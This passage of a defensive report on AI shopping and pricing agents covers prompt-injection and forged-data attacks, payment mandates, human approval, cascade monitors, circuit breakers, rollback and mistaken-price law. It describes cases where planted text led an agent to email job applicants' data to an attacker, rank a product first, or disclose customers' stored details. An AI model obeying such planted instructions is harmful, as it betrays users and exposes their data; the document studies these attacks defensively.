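CaMeL therefore prevented very few of these attacks on the two strongest models, and it considerably reduced the number of tasks they completed. A test that Anthropic commissioned also suggests that recent models resist planted instructions well. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's automated check switched on.

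However, both tests used attacks prepared in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a zero on such a test doesn't mean a system is immune, and cite a public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. CaMeL has the advantage of not relying on the model to recognise an attack, which matters most to a retailer whose cheap model is easily fooled. But weaker models also tend to lose more of their ability to complete tasks under CaMeL.

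### When protected agents pass text to each other

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another, even if both use CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents: a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. They asked the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of job applications over Slack, after planting an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

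The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as outside data, and their programs didn't change. But the coordinator put the summary containing the planted text into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats messages from the coordinator as instructions from its user, so its planning model read the text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

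The researchers' solution gives agents one channel for instructions, which the next agent's planning model can read, and another for data, which it can't. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains information from a tool. With this change, no attack succeeded against any of the five models, but the share of industrial tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

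The guarantee covers agents arranged in a tree, where each one takes instructions from a single parent. The example retailer's pricing and fulfilment agents don't fit this arrangement, because they affect each other through a shared sales record. The solution also lets outside data determine which of the program's existing steps run. If the retailer's program reorders whenever a supplier's page shows low stock, a false stock figure can still trigger the order.

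### False data that contains no instruction

An attacker does not have to give instructions. A dishonest supplier might send an email that includes text made to look like a second email, from the retailer's purchasing manager, with a new agreed cost of $44. Email software would handle this as one message from the supplier, but a language model might read it as two and treat the forged one as genuine.

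Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested 108 attacks of this kind against an agent running on GPT-5.2. With no added defence, planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time and forged data 49.1%. A prompt-injection filter caught none of the forgeries.

CaMeL's basic design reduced the attack success rate to 25%. Its planning model wasn't exposed to the forged data, but the quarantined model sometimes extracted the wrong value, which the program then used. Only CaMeL's strict mode, which tracks the influence of outside data much more thoroughly, stopped every attack. The table compares it with two lighter defences. One adds a random code to the names of genuine data fields so attackers can't easily imitate them. The other, Progent, blocks actions that break a written permission policy.

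| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Few retailers would accept an agent that completes just over a third of its tasks. Progent is a more practical compromise, but it still let through more than a fifth of the attacks.

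These attacks misrepresented where data came from. A false number from a correctly identified source is harder to stop. A rival could advertise a product for $51 without having any to sell, and the pricing agent would match it. The quarantined model would extract the right figure, the interpreter would label it correctly, and the program would do what the employee asked. Labels record only where a number came from, so they can't show that it is false. A policy that banned all outside figures would stop this, but would also make price matching impossible. The retailer could instead compare several independent sources and use a cost floor to limit the loss if they are wrong.

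### Signed payment mandates

Some newer payment systems require evidence that an agent has authority to buy something. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), whose sample code Louck examined, uses signed mandates as that evidence. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes the contribution as a step towards a common standard.

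AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses one mandate for the goods and another for the payment. Each can be open, which means that it sets limits for a future purchase, or closed, which means that it covers one exact purchase. When the user isn't present, the process works like this:

1. The user approves the limits on a screen that no language model controls. The resulting open mandates also identify the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
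2. The agent chooses the goods, and the seller sends it a signed list of items and prices.
3. The agent uses its own key to sign closed mandates for that purchase.
4. The seller checks the mandate for the goods, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the mandate for the payment. Both must do this in ordinary software.

A code calculated from the seller's list links the payment to the goods. If anyone changes an item or a price, the code no longer matches. If the user is present, they approve the exact purchase instead of setting limits beforehand.

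AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification includes a range for each payment, a total budget and a list of permitted payees. If the example retailer's suppliers accepted AP2, its fulfilment agent could use a mandate that expired each evening and allowed payments only to existing suppliers, up to $15,000 each and $120,000 in total. Those limits would still apply to anyone who stole the agent's key.

The retailer gets less protection from its own mistakes when it is the seller. If its pricing agent prices a $60 product at $6, its systems will sign the list with that price, and every later check will confirm that the customer agreed to pay $6.

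Mandates also can't show that the agent made a good choice. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this in January with a shopping agent that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and used an earlier version of AP2. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes and hid an instruction in one product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the user's request. The signatures stayed valid because the attack influenced the agent before anyone signed anything.

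The researchers also posed as a malicious user and asked for other customers' stored details. The agent disclosed some of these details in two of ten trials and partly attempted to in three more.

This was a small test of one model and one shopping request. In Louck's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was much easier to mislead than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a stronger model might have resisted. The test measured rankings rather than completed purchases, and the user could still reject the shoes before signing. Without a user present, only the limits in the open mandate would remain as protection, and a bad pair of shoes at a permitted price would pass them.

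### When human approval helps

A person can notice what fixed rules miss, such as a price that is above cost but absurd for the season. But people who receive too many approval requests may stop examining them closely, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

The best measurement of human approval comes from a study of 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic commissioned. The testers worked on a coding task with an AI agent and approved its commands as they went. The researchers replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

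Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was promoting a product that replaces these requests. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, with less to lose than a manager responsible for real stock, though a Citigroup trader handling real money dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that approval fatigue is real but notes that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

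People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic's users reject 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans its agent proposes. Some of that difference must come from plans being more open to disagreement, so it doesn't prove that people spot more errors in them. But it suggests asking a manager to approve one plan, such as a 15% sale on garden furniture until Sunday, instead of dozens of separate price changes.

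The example retailer can use its hard limits to decide which actions need approval. Suppose its agent changes 200 prices a day and a manager has 15 minutes to review them. Checking every change leaves 4.5 seconds for each. If only four changes fall outside the limits, the manager has almost four minutes for each. The retailer might require approval for:

- A price below $45, or more than 15% from its reference
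- Changes to more than 20 products in an hour
- A stock order above $15,000, or daily orders above $120,000
- A new supplier, or new bank details for an existing one

The six agencies recommend classifying actions by their likely impact and by how easily the organisation can reverse them. They also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If the agent made this decision, someone could manipulate it into acting without requesting approval.

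The manager also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. In Choi and colleagues' attacks on coding agents, the agents asked for permission but used the forged data to explain their requests, which made harmful actions look reasonable. A useful request would show the old price, new price, cost and stock, taken directly from the retailer's records. The manager's answer should come through a secure login, so nobody can fake it with a document like the board minutes that fooled the vending agents. If nobody answers, the price should stay as it is.

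Automated and human checks can also work together. Anthropic's system goes back to asking the user for approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### How the five designs compare

The table gives the likely effect of each design if the retailer sets it up correctly.

| Design | Agent's own error | Prompt injection | False data | Stolen credentials |
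|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived permissions | Confine it to permitted actions | Confine it to permitted actions | Little help if the action is permitted | Restrict what a thief can do, and for how long |
| Hard limits | Reduce the loss | Reduce the loss, but an attacker can stay just inside them | Reduce the loss, unless the limits use the same false data | Reduce the loss, if the key can't change the limits |
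| CaMeL | Little help, because the plan itself may be wrong | Stops planted text from adding actions, but needs separate channels between agents | Basic design stops some forgeries; strict mode stopped all those tested but prevents much ordinary work | No help if the thief bypasses the agent |
| Signed payment mandates | Block purchases outside the signed limits | Block purchases outside the limits, but not bad choices within them | Same as for prompt injection | Limit a thief who has the agent's key, but not one who has the user's |
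| Human approval | Can catch rare, large errors | Can catch unusual actions, if the request shows independent figures | Weak if the approver sees the same false data | Helps only if the stolen key can't approve actions or avoid the check |

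## How can a cascade be halted once it has begun?

Some wrong actions will get past every limit set in advance, and the loss then depends on how long they take to stop. If the example retailer's prices fall to $6, it loses $780,000 if the wrong sales end after 10 minutes and $2.34 million if they end after 30. To set a target for stopping time, the retailer has to divide it into the time needed to detect the error, decide to halt, and make the halt take effect in every system that matters.

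On 12 June 2025, a policy update with blank fields crashed the software that authorises requests to Google's services, causing a cloud outage. According to Google's published account, which Ventrata, a business whose checkout was affected, reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within 10. The software's new code had an off switch, which the engineers had ready about 25 minutes into the outage and finished rolling out at 40 minutes.

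Detection was therefore the quickest part, and making the halt take effect took most of the time. At that pace, the example retailer would have sold its last unit 10 minutes before the switch reached every system. Meeting a five-minute target, with one minute for detection, one for the decision and three for the halt to take effect, would limit the loss to $390,000. The retailer can eliminate the minute spent on the decision by letting software halt sales without human approval.

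### Simple business checks

The example retailer normally sells 2,000 units a day, or about 1.4 a minute, and makes $15 on each after postage. An error that cuts every price to $6 changes three simple measures at once.

| Measure | Normally | After the error | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per order | $15 | −$39 | Errors in the recorded cost |
| Orders per minute | 1.4 | 2,000 | Errors that attract few buyers |
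| Share of prices changed in an hour | About 4% | 100% | An error in a single product |

Monitoring the share of prices changed can raise an alarm before anyone buys, and monitoring profit per order can raise one after a single sale. Orders per minute is a less precise signal, because a successful promotion can look the same as a pricing error.

A price that is far too high takes longer to detect, because the only sign in the sales data is that orders stop. If orders normally arrive at random around the clock, and about one five-minute period in 1,000 has none, an alarm triggered by five minutes without orders would go off falsely every three or four days. Only about one 10-minute period in a million would have no orders by chance. Waiting the extra five minutes costs the retailer about $100 in lost profit, so it can wait for the 10-minute gap before acting on this kind of error.

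### Monitoring how agents influence each other

A monitor can also look for a cascade in the agents' behaviour, before the cascade produces a bad price. In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that tracks four channels: messages between agents, shared memory, tools, and signs of how each agent is running, such as delays and errors. After every turn, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict another's, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts.

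The estimates form a grid with a row and a column for each agent. CASPIAN calculates the grid's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the main pattern of influence and of the next strongest. It then works out the gap between them:

g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁

The gap between λ₁ and λ₂ stays wide in normal teamwork but narrows in a cascade, because influence grows and the patterns start to reinforce each other. For example, if λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ rises from 0.4 to 0.75, the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.25.

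CASPIAN goes on watch when the gap narrows and influence grows. It raises an alarm immediately if the pattern has also changed abruptly or spread across several channels, and if a strong enough path connects the agents. Otherwise it keeps watching for 1/g turns, rounded up, where g is the gap, so a gap of 0.25 gives four turns. It then raises an alarm if the warning signs were present for at least half of that time and the pattern changed abruptly or spread across channels at least once.

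Venkatesh and colleagues tested it on 558 attack tasks and 169 harmless ones, each in four software frameworks, for 2,908 runs. The table shows results for one framework, AutoGen, with each monitor's threshold set so that 5% of harmless runs cause a false alarm.

| Monitor | Attacks detected | Attacks detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, which screens messages | 28.4% | 19.8% |
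| Language model reading the last 10 turns | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| Language model reading the whole run afterwards | 71.3% | – |
| BlindGuard, which looks for unusual agents | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| CASPIAN | 86.8% | 79.2% |

Across all four frameworks, CASPIAN detected 79% of attacks, and 74% within five turns. Its results for the LLM Debate framework are inconsistent. The comparison with other monitors lists 84.2%, but the breakdown by attack type has no figure above 76.1%. Even the lower figures are better than any other monitor's.

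Venkatesh and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the live alarm, which produced the five-turn figures. They calculated the 5% false-alarm rate from the strongest signal in each complete run. If each of the example retailer's 200 daily price reviews counted as one run, a 5% rate would mean ten false alarms a day.

CASPIAN adds less than 1% to the running time, but the agents are slow. In successful attacks a turn took 19 to 30 seconds, so five turns take about 90 to 150 seconds. The example retailer could lose $120,000 to $195,000 in that time, whereas a check on profit per order would have been triggered by the first sale.

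Venkatesh and colleagues didn't compare CASPIAN with business checks, and their tasks didn't involve prices. The two probably catch different things. CASPIAN might detect a false claim spreading between the planning and buying agents while every price is still normal. But if the pricing agent misplaces a decimal point and the other agents use its price as they always do, their pattern of influence may not change, so CASPIAN could miss the error. CASPIAN also needs logs from every agent, which a retailer can't get from its suppliers. With only the agents' messages, it detected 61% of attacks. The researchers didn't test it against attackers who try to evade it, leaving that for future work.

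CASPIAN may be more useful for deciding what to shut down. It correctly identified the agent where the attack began in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the framework and the set of tests.

### Circuit breakers in software

A circuit breaker is a mechanism that automatically stops an activity when a measured value crosses a threshold. Exchanges use them to halt trading, and programmers place them between one piece of software and another. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* gives them three states:

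- Closed: requests pass through, and the breaker counts recent failures.
- Open: after too many failures, the breaker rejects every request immediately.
- Half-open: after a set time, the breaker lets a few requests through as a test. It closes if they succeed and opens again if any fails.

Programmers designed circuit breakers for services that crash or respond slowly. When a customer buys a $60 product for $6, the checkout works and the payment succeeds, so the breaker counts no failures. The retailer therefore has to define a failure itself, for example as any order that loses money. Microsoft's software allows custom definitions like this, but the company cautions against using breakers in place of proper error handling in the business logic.

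The usual settings don't suit a shop either. Microsoft (2025) lists settings that open the breaker if 10% of at least 100 requests fail within 30 seconds, and test the service again after five seconds. With the $6 error, the breaker would open after about three seconds and 100 orders, which would lose $3,900 if they shipped. But a smaller error that attracted 150 orders a minute would never reach 100 in 30 seconds, and could cost $5,850 a minute indefinitely. For a shop with 1.4 orders a minute, three loss-making orders in a row would be a better trigger.

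A five-second break is also far too short, because a wrong price doesn't correct itself. The circuit breaker should stay open until a person has found the cause. It can then go half-open, letting the pricing agent change the prices of two products while an employee watches the results.

A gradual restart also protects other systems. When Google's authorisation software recovered in June 2025, so many copies restarted together in one large region that they overloaded the database they all needed, and full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. A fulfilment agent that returns after a day and orders everything it missed could similarly overload a supplier.

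The position of a circuit breaker matters as much as its settings. A breaker between the pricing agent and the catalogue stops new price changes but leaves products already priced at $6 on sale. The retailer needs another breaker at the checkout and a third between the fulfilment agent and its suppliers.

### Dividing the shop into cells

Ships have internal walls so that a hole in the hull floods only one compartment. *What is a cell-based architecture?*, from Amazon Web Services, applies the same idea to software. Engineers run several independent copies of a service, called cells, and a simple router sends each request to one of them. With ten cells, a failure in one leaves 90% of requests unaffected.

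The example retailer could split its 200 products into ten groups of 20, each with its own copy of the pricing agent and its own access key. If one copy goes wrong, the retailer can lose at most $234,000 on the stock in that group. It can also pause that group and keep selling the other 180 products.

Cells also stop one failure from using up a shared resource. False demand for 20 products could use up the shop's whole $120,000 daily limit on stock orders, leaving the other 180 without new stock. A separate $12,000 limit for each group prevents this. Separate warehouse queues would similarly keep thousands of mispriced orders from delaying other customers' orders.

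Running many cells takes more work because engineers must update and monitor each copy of the service. AWS's *Cell deployment* describes companies going from one copy to tens, hundreds or even thousands, and calls this a very complex challenge.

Cells also fail together if they share data. Google ran its authorisation software separately in each region but copied policy data to all of them within seconds, so the blank fields crashed the software in every region. Similarly, ten pricing agents that read the same faulty exchange rate will all set wrong prices.

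### Releasing price changes in stages

Sending a change to a few places first gives the retailer a chance to catch errors that cells don't stop from spreading. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic, learned this from two outages in late 2025. It released new software in stages but sent settings changes to data centres in hundreds of cities almost instantly. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a wrong setting took down its network within seconds each time. The first outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, and the second lasted 25 minutes.

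Cloudflare now releases most settings in stages too. A team defines in advance which measurements would count as failure, and software automatically reverses any change that produces them. The company's own staff or non-paying customers usually receive changes first. Staged releases can still be frequent. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* follow-up, from May 2026, describes a system that started more than 50 of them in a week.

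If the example retailer released its price changes to two products for 10 minutes before the other 198, the $6 error would bring in 200 orders and cost $7,800 instead of $780,000. This works only if software compares the first results with a standard before releasing the remaining changes; otherwise, staging the release delays the loss by 10 minutes without preventing it.

The retailer also has to decide how long each stage should last. Amazon waits at least an hour after the earliest stages of a software release and at least 12 hours after the first regional one, according to Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*. Its teams can also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests. Two products that each sell ten units a day would take five days to reach 100 orders, but only five minutes if they were mispriced at $6. Staging therefore quickly exposes prices that are much too low, but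 is slow to expose those that are too high or only slightly wrong.

### Holding orders before dispatch

A holding period between payment and dispatch gives the retailer more time to notice an error before it loses goods. The example retailer's warehouse ships 2,000 parcels an hour, so every hour of mispriced orders costs $78,000. If orders wait an hour before packing, and an employee freezes the queue within that hour, no parcels leave. Slower delivery options had a similar effect in the penny sale of 2014.

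The retailer can hold only the orders that lose money or form part of a sudden surge in one product. Other orders then ship on time, which avoids annoying customers who paid for fast delivery. However, if the checks that trigger the hold miss a bad order, it still ships, and if they flag a normal order by mistake, it is delayed.

Holding stock orders to suppliers has a less obvious drawback, because it lengthens the lead time. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, with a five-day average, lengthening the lead time from two days to three raises the minimum variance of the shop's orders from 2.12 to 2.92 times that of its sales. Delaying every stock order to guard against rare errors would therefore worsen the ordinary bullwhip effect, so a retailer would do better to hold only unusually large orders.

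### Why revoking an agent's access isn't enough

Cancelling a compromised agent's key stops only its new requests. Connected systems continue to process the wrong prices and orders it has already sent.

| Already under way | Why it continues | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Price updates queued for marketplaces | The retailer's software has already accepted them | Deleting them, or rejecting them on delivery |
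| Wrong prices on the website | The site reads the catalogue, not the agent | Restoring the prices and clearing stored copies |
| Paid orders | Order management now controls them | A hold on dispatch |
| Stock orders | The fulfilment agent has its own valid key | Pausing that agent and contacting suppliers |
| Demand forecasts | The false sales are still in the records | Removing those sales from the forecasting data |

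An old instruction can also undo the repair. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025) describes a similar problem that caused a major outage in October 2025. Several programs were updating the addresses that customers' software uses to find a database service. One was running late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it acted, another program had applied a more recent plan. The late program overwrote this with its old one. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan, which left the service with no address. The automation couldn't repair the damage, so staff had to.

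Suppose the example retailer's agent queues a $6 price for a marketplace at 10.00. An employee cancels the agent's key at 10.05 and restores the price to $60. If the queue is slow, the $6 price could arrive at 10.07 and replace the correct one. Cancelling the key doesn't prevent this because the software checked the key only when the message entered the queue.

The retailer can give every message a number that identifies the current period of normal operation. When it calls a halt, it raises the number. The catalogue, checkout and purchasing system check the number just before recording a change and reject any message with a lower one. This also stops messages from other agents that are still acting on the wrong price. A marketplace or supplier won't check the number unless it has agreed to, so the retailer must still send it a correction and confirm that the correction arrived.

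Staff also need to be able to reach the controls. During Cloudflare's outages, its security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since created backup ways to log in to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026. Google's status page was down because it relied on the service that had failed, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

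### What should the shop do while the agents are off?

The example retailer has three main options, each suited to a different problem: restore the last prices a person approved, pause sales, or let staff order stock by hand.

Restoring approved prices keeps the shop open and resembles what Cloudflare calls "fail stale", where software that can't read new settings keeps using the last ones that worked. The retailer should restore the last approved price, not the previous one, because the agent could have made several wrong changes in a row. The approved price can also be out of date. If a supplier has raised a product's cost from $40 to $58 since the retailer approved a price of $60, that price no longer covers the product and its postage. The software should compare each restored price with current costs, including postage, and pause sales of any product whose price doesn't cover them.

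Pausing sales is the safest choice when nobody knows which prices or costs to trust. The example retailer would lose about $1,250 of profit an hour if none of the customers came back later. The pause must also reach the fulfilment agent, so that it doesn't cancel supplier orders because nothing is selling.

Manual ordering is the easiest to arrange. The retailer holds 300 units of each product and sells ten a day, so it could stop ordering for a week without running out, provided the false sale hasn't used up the stock. It can therefore pause stock orders on much weaker evidence than it would need to close the shop.

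Fallback plans can fail too. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* compares them to staff writing flight times on whiteboards when an airport's screens fail, which is necessary but hard to read, hard to keep current and prone to mistakes. Amazon almost never uses fallbacks in its own software, according to a summary by AWS. During the October 2025 outage, AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned. The site was designed to bypass an account-checking system if it didn't respond, but the system responded with invalid answers, so the site locked out legitimate customers. A shop could make the same mistake by switching to approved prices only when the agent sends no price.

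### When is a halt worth the lost sales?

A halt is worthwhile if the loss it is likely to avoid exceeds the cost of the halt:

p × A > S

Here *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *A* is the loss avoided if it is, and *S* is the profit lost while sales are paused.

Suppose an employee needs 15 minutes to investigate an alarm. If all 200 products really are on sale for $6, pausing for those 15 minutes avoids a loss of $1.17 million. If the alarm is false, the pause costs about $312. The retailer should therefore halt whenever

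p > 312 ÷ 1,170,000 ≈ 0.00027

or about one chance in 3,700. Almost any alarm of this kind justifies a pause.

The same rule gives a different answer when false alarms are frequent. If CASPIAN raised ten a day, as it might, closing the checkout for each one would cost the retailer about $3,100 a day, a tenth of its normal profit. CASPIAN would reach 3,700 false alarms in about a year, so the closures would be worth their cost only if they prevented an error of this size roughly once a year. It would be cheaper to let CASPIAN's alarms pause stock orders and price changes, and to close the checkout only when a business check also finds a problem.

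A smaller error may never justify pausing sales. If an attacker holds every price at $51, the retailer still earns $6 a sale, and a pause would lose that too. Restoring the approved prices corrects the error and keeps the sales.

Automatic halts can also cause damage. In the AWS outage, faulty health checks made the software remove working equipment from service, and customers had more trouble connecting until engineers turned off the automatic removal. AWS is now limiting how much capacity this mechanism can remove. The example retailer couldn't safely copy that limit for its checkout, because if all 200 prices are wrong, the halt must cover all 200.

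An attacker might trigger a halt deliberately. If 200 orders in a minute close the checkout, a rival could place and then cancel that many at the start of a holiday sale, when an hour's closure costs far more than $1,250. The rival could repeat this until staff raised the threshold or began to ignore the alarm, and then attack the prices. A trigger based on profit per order is harder to exploit, because an outsider can't place a loss-making order unless a price is already wrong. The retailer can also reduce what an attacker gains from a halt by pausing only the affected products, and by restoring approved prices instead of closing the checkout whenever it trusts its cost records.

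## Can the damage be undone, and who bears the loss?

By the time the example retailer stopped its warehouse, three hours into the $6 error, it had shipped 6,000 parcels and had 54,000 paid orders waiting. Shipping those too would cost another $2.1 million (54,000 × $39). Whether the retailer loses that money depends on what its software can reverse and whether it can legally refuse the orders.

### What the retailer can take back

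| Action | Can the retailer reverse it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Draft price | Yes, by erasing it | Nothing |
| Live price | Yes, by replacing it | Orders placed in the meantime |
| Card charge | Yes, with a refund | Processing fees |
| Supplier order before the cut-off | Yes, by cancelling it | Usually nothing |
| Supplier order after the cut-off | Only if the supplier agrees | A fee or unwanted stock |
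| Delivered goods | Usually only if the customer agrees | Postage both ways |
| A rival's price cut | No | Lost sales until the rival raises its price |

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on how AI agents can change course during a task, separates an agent's own information from its effects on the world. Software can always delete the information, but it can reverse only some of the effects. The paper argues that which effects can be reversed depends on the agent's tools, so a company can work this out before the agent starts.

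A delivery, for example, can be reversible in theory but not in practice. Getting a unit back saves the retailer $40, so after paying $5 for return postage and the $6 refund, it could offer the customer up to $29 more to return the product. Most customers would still keep it, because they would get at most $35 for something that normally sells for $60.

### Compensating transactions

A database can treat several changes as one transaction, so that either all of them happen or none do. It can do this by locking the records involved until the last change is complete. But an online order can take days, and locking a product's stock record for that long would stop everyone else from buying it.

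Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long job into shorter transactions, each of which finishes and releases its records. If the job fails partway, the software runs compensating transactions, which are new actions that offset the earlier ones without erasing them. With *T* for a step, *C* for its compensating transaction and *j* for the last step completed, the sequence is

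T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Take a $6 order that has reached the warehouse queue. The retailer's software has recorded the order, reserved a unit, charged the card and notified the warehouse. It reverses these steps as follows:

1. Remove the order from the warehouse queue, and wait for confirmation that the parcel hasn't left.
2. Refund the $6.
3. Release the reserved unit so that another customer can buy it for $60.
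4. Mark the order as cancelled and tell the customer. The original record stays, because the accounts must show both the charge and the refund.

If the software issued the refund first, the warehouse could ship the parcel in the meantime. A compensating transaction can also fail. When the payment company doesn't answer, the software has to resend the request with the same reference number, so that the company can tell both requests are for the same refund. Otherwise, the customer might receive $12 instead of $6. Paying all 54,000 refunds twice would cost an extra $324,000.

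Other programs can act on each step of a job before the job ends, so reversing an order doesn't reverse what they did. The fulfilment agent has already counted 300 sales of each product. Using the same five-day average and stock target as before, it would order 416 units of each, or 83,200 in total, for $3.3 million. Once the retailer cancels the customers' orders, it has 54,000 units back on sale and needs hardly any of the new ones. Cancelling the supplier orders before the cut-off might cost nothing. If the suppliers charged 10% of the order value after the cut-off, the retailer would pay about $333,000.

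### Undo systems for AI agents

Researchers have adapted these ideas to AI agents, and *POLAR* (2026) describes two examples. SagaLLM, which Chang and Geng presented in 2025, prepares compensating actions while it plans a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. A language model writes these actions, so the repair could contain mistakes too. STRATUS records its agents' actions, and a separate undo agent reverses them if the system gets worse. *POLAR*'s own method works out a possible reversal before an action runs and blocks the action if it would be too hard to undo.

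Some actions destroy the information needed to reverse them. In *CoAgent* (2026), every tool therefore has one part that saves what a reversal would need, one that makes the change, and one that restores the earlier state. A tool for changing 200 prices would first save the old ones. But CoAgent deletes the saved copy once the agent's session commits, so a retailer that discovers the error the next morning couldn't use it to restore the old prices.

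CoAgent treats payments and external emails as unrecoverable and delays them until the agents ahead in its order have finished. *Cordon* (2026) also delays outward-facing actions. It makes reversible changes in a separate copy of the data, places external actions in an outbox, and releases everything only after checking the job as a whole. In tests, Cordon reduced failures involving irreversible effects while agents continued to complete ordinary tasks, though it added modest delays and extra approval requests. A retailer could use such an outbox for supplier orders and price changes, but it would still have to compare each price with the item's cost, because a price of $6 would otherwise pass as valid.

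These systems also depend on accurate descriptions of what each tool does. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a standard way to declare how reversible each action is. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, already has labels such as "read-only" and "destructive", but the paper warns against relying on labels from an untrusted source. An attacker who controlled a payment tool could label it read-only.

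*Always-On Agents*, a survey published in June 2026, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agent systems. None of the works measured how well a system could reverse external effects after the agent had lost its authority. Once the retailer cancelled a compromised agent's key, that agent could no longer issue refunds or cancel orders, so the retailer needs a separate account that can. The survey recommends linking every external action to the record that justified it. The retailer could then trace a wrong price to every sale and supplier order that resulted from it.

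### How exchanges cancel mistaken trades

A stock exchange can cancel a completed trade between two other parties. After the flash crash of 2010, US exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the worst of the fall. They chose that threshold after the event, then adopted fixed thresholds for future events. If an event affected more than 20 stocks, the exchanges would cancel only trades at least 30% away from a reference price, usually the last price before the disruption.

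Knight Capital's runaway orders involved 154 stocks, but the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six, because most of the prices were fairly close to the market price. The exchange decides whether to cancel a trade based on how far its price is from the market price, not on whether the trader meant to place the order. This protects the other party to the trade, who may have relied on it when making their next trade.

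A $6 price for a $60 product is 90% too low, so the retailer's sales would easily pass a 30% test. But no exchange oversees its website, so the retailer has to defend any cancellations itself if customers challenge them.

### When a mistaken price binds the seller

*Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, concerns a very similar mistake. On 8 January 2003, an employee of a related company accidentally cut the price of a Hewlett-Packard laser printer to S$66 on three websites while working on a training template. The normal price was S$3,854 on two of them and S$3,448 on the third. Nobody at Digilandmall noticed for five days. By then, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers, and an automated system had confirmed the orders. Digilandmall refused to deliver, and six buyers, who together had ordered about 1,600 printers, sued.

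The evidence included the buyers' messages and searches from that night. After a friend told him the price was probably a mistake, the first buyer ordered 100 printers, then emailed 54 people to say he didn't know whether it was an error but there was "no harm trying". Others looked up the normal price before ordering. One of them ordered 760 printers and expected to make more than a million dollars.

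A seller must normally honour a contract even if it made a mistake. The court applied an exception that makes the contract void if the buyer actually knows the seller has made a mistake about a fundamental term, such as the price. Judges can infer this knowledge from the circumstances, and a buyer who deliberately ignores the obvious counts as knowing. The court concluded that the six buyers knew about the mistake, so Digilandmall didn't have to supply the printers.

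However, if the buyer merely ought to have known, the contract stands unless the buyer also behaved improperly, for example by deliberately keeping quiet about a suspicion. In that case, judges can set the contract aside, but they will consider anyone who has since acquired rights in good faith.

Under these rules, the example retailer's 54,000 orders could have different outcomes. A customer who checked the usual price, bought 100 units and told friends to hurry would have a weak claim, but someone who bought one unit might honestly have believed it was a clearance sale. At $51, hardly anyone would suspect a mistake, so the retailer would almost certainly have to honour the orders.

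Many shops avoid this problem by stating in their terms that no contract exists until they dispatch the goods. Where the law permits such a term, the retailer could cancel the unshipped orders without proving what any buyer knew. The term wouldn't help with the 6,000 parcels already shipped.

### When two programs make the contract

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, programs placed the orders on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its program placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update this program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing orders for ether, and the existing offers gradually ran out.

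Six days later, because of the shortage of offers, Quoine's software calculated that two traders might not be able to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2, another trading firm, had a program that normally based its prices on other offers. Because there were too few offers, the program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin.

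Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described completed orders as irreversible. A risk notice on its website said Quoine could cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but all five judges agreed that the notice wasn't part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid because of a mistake.

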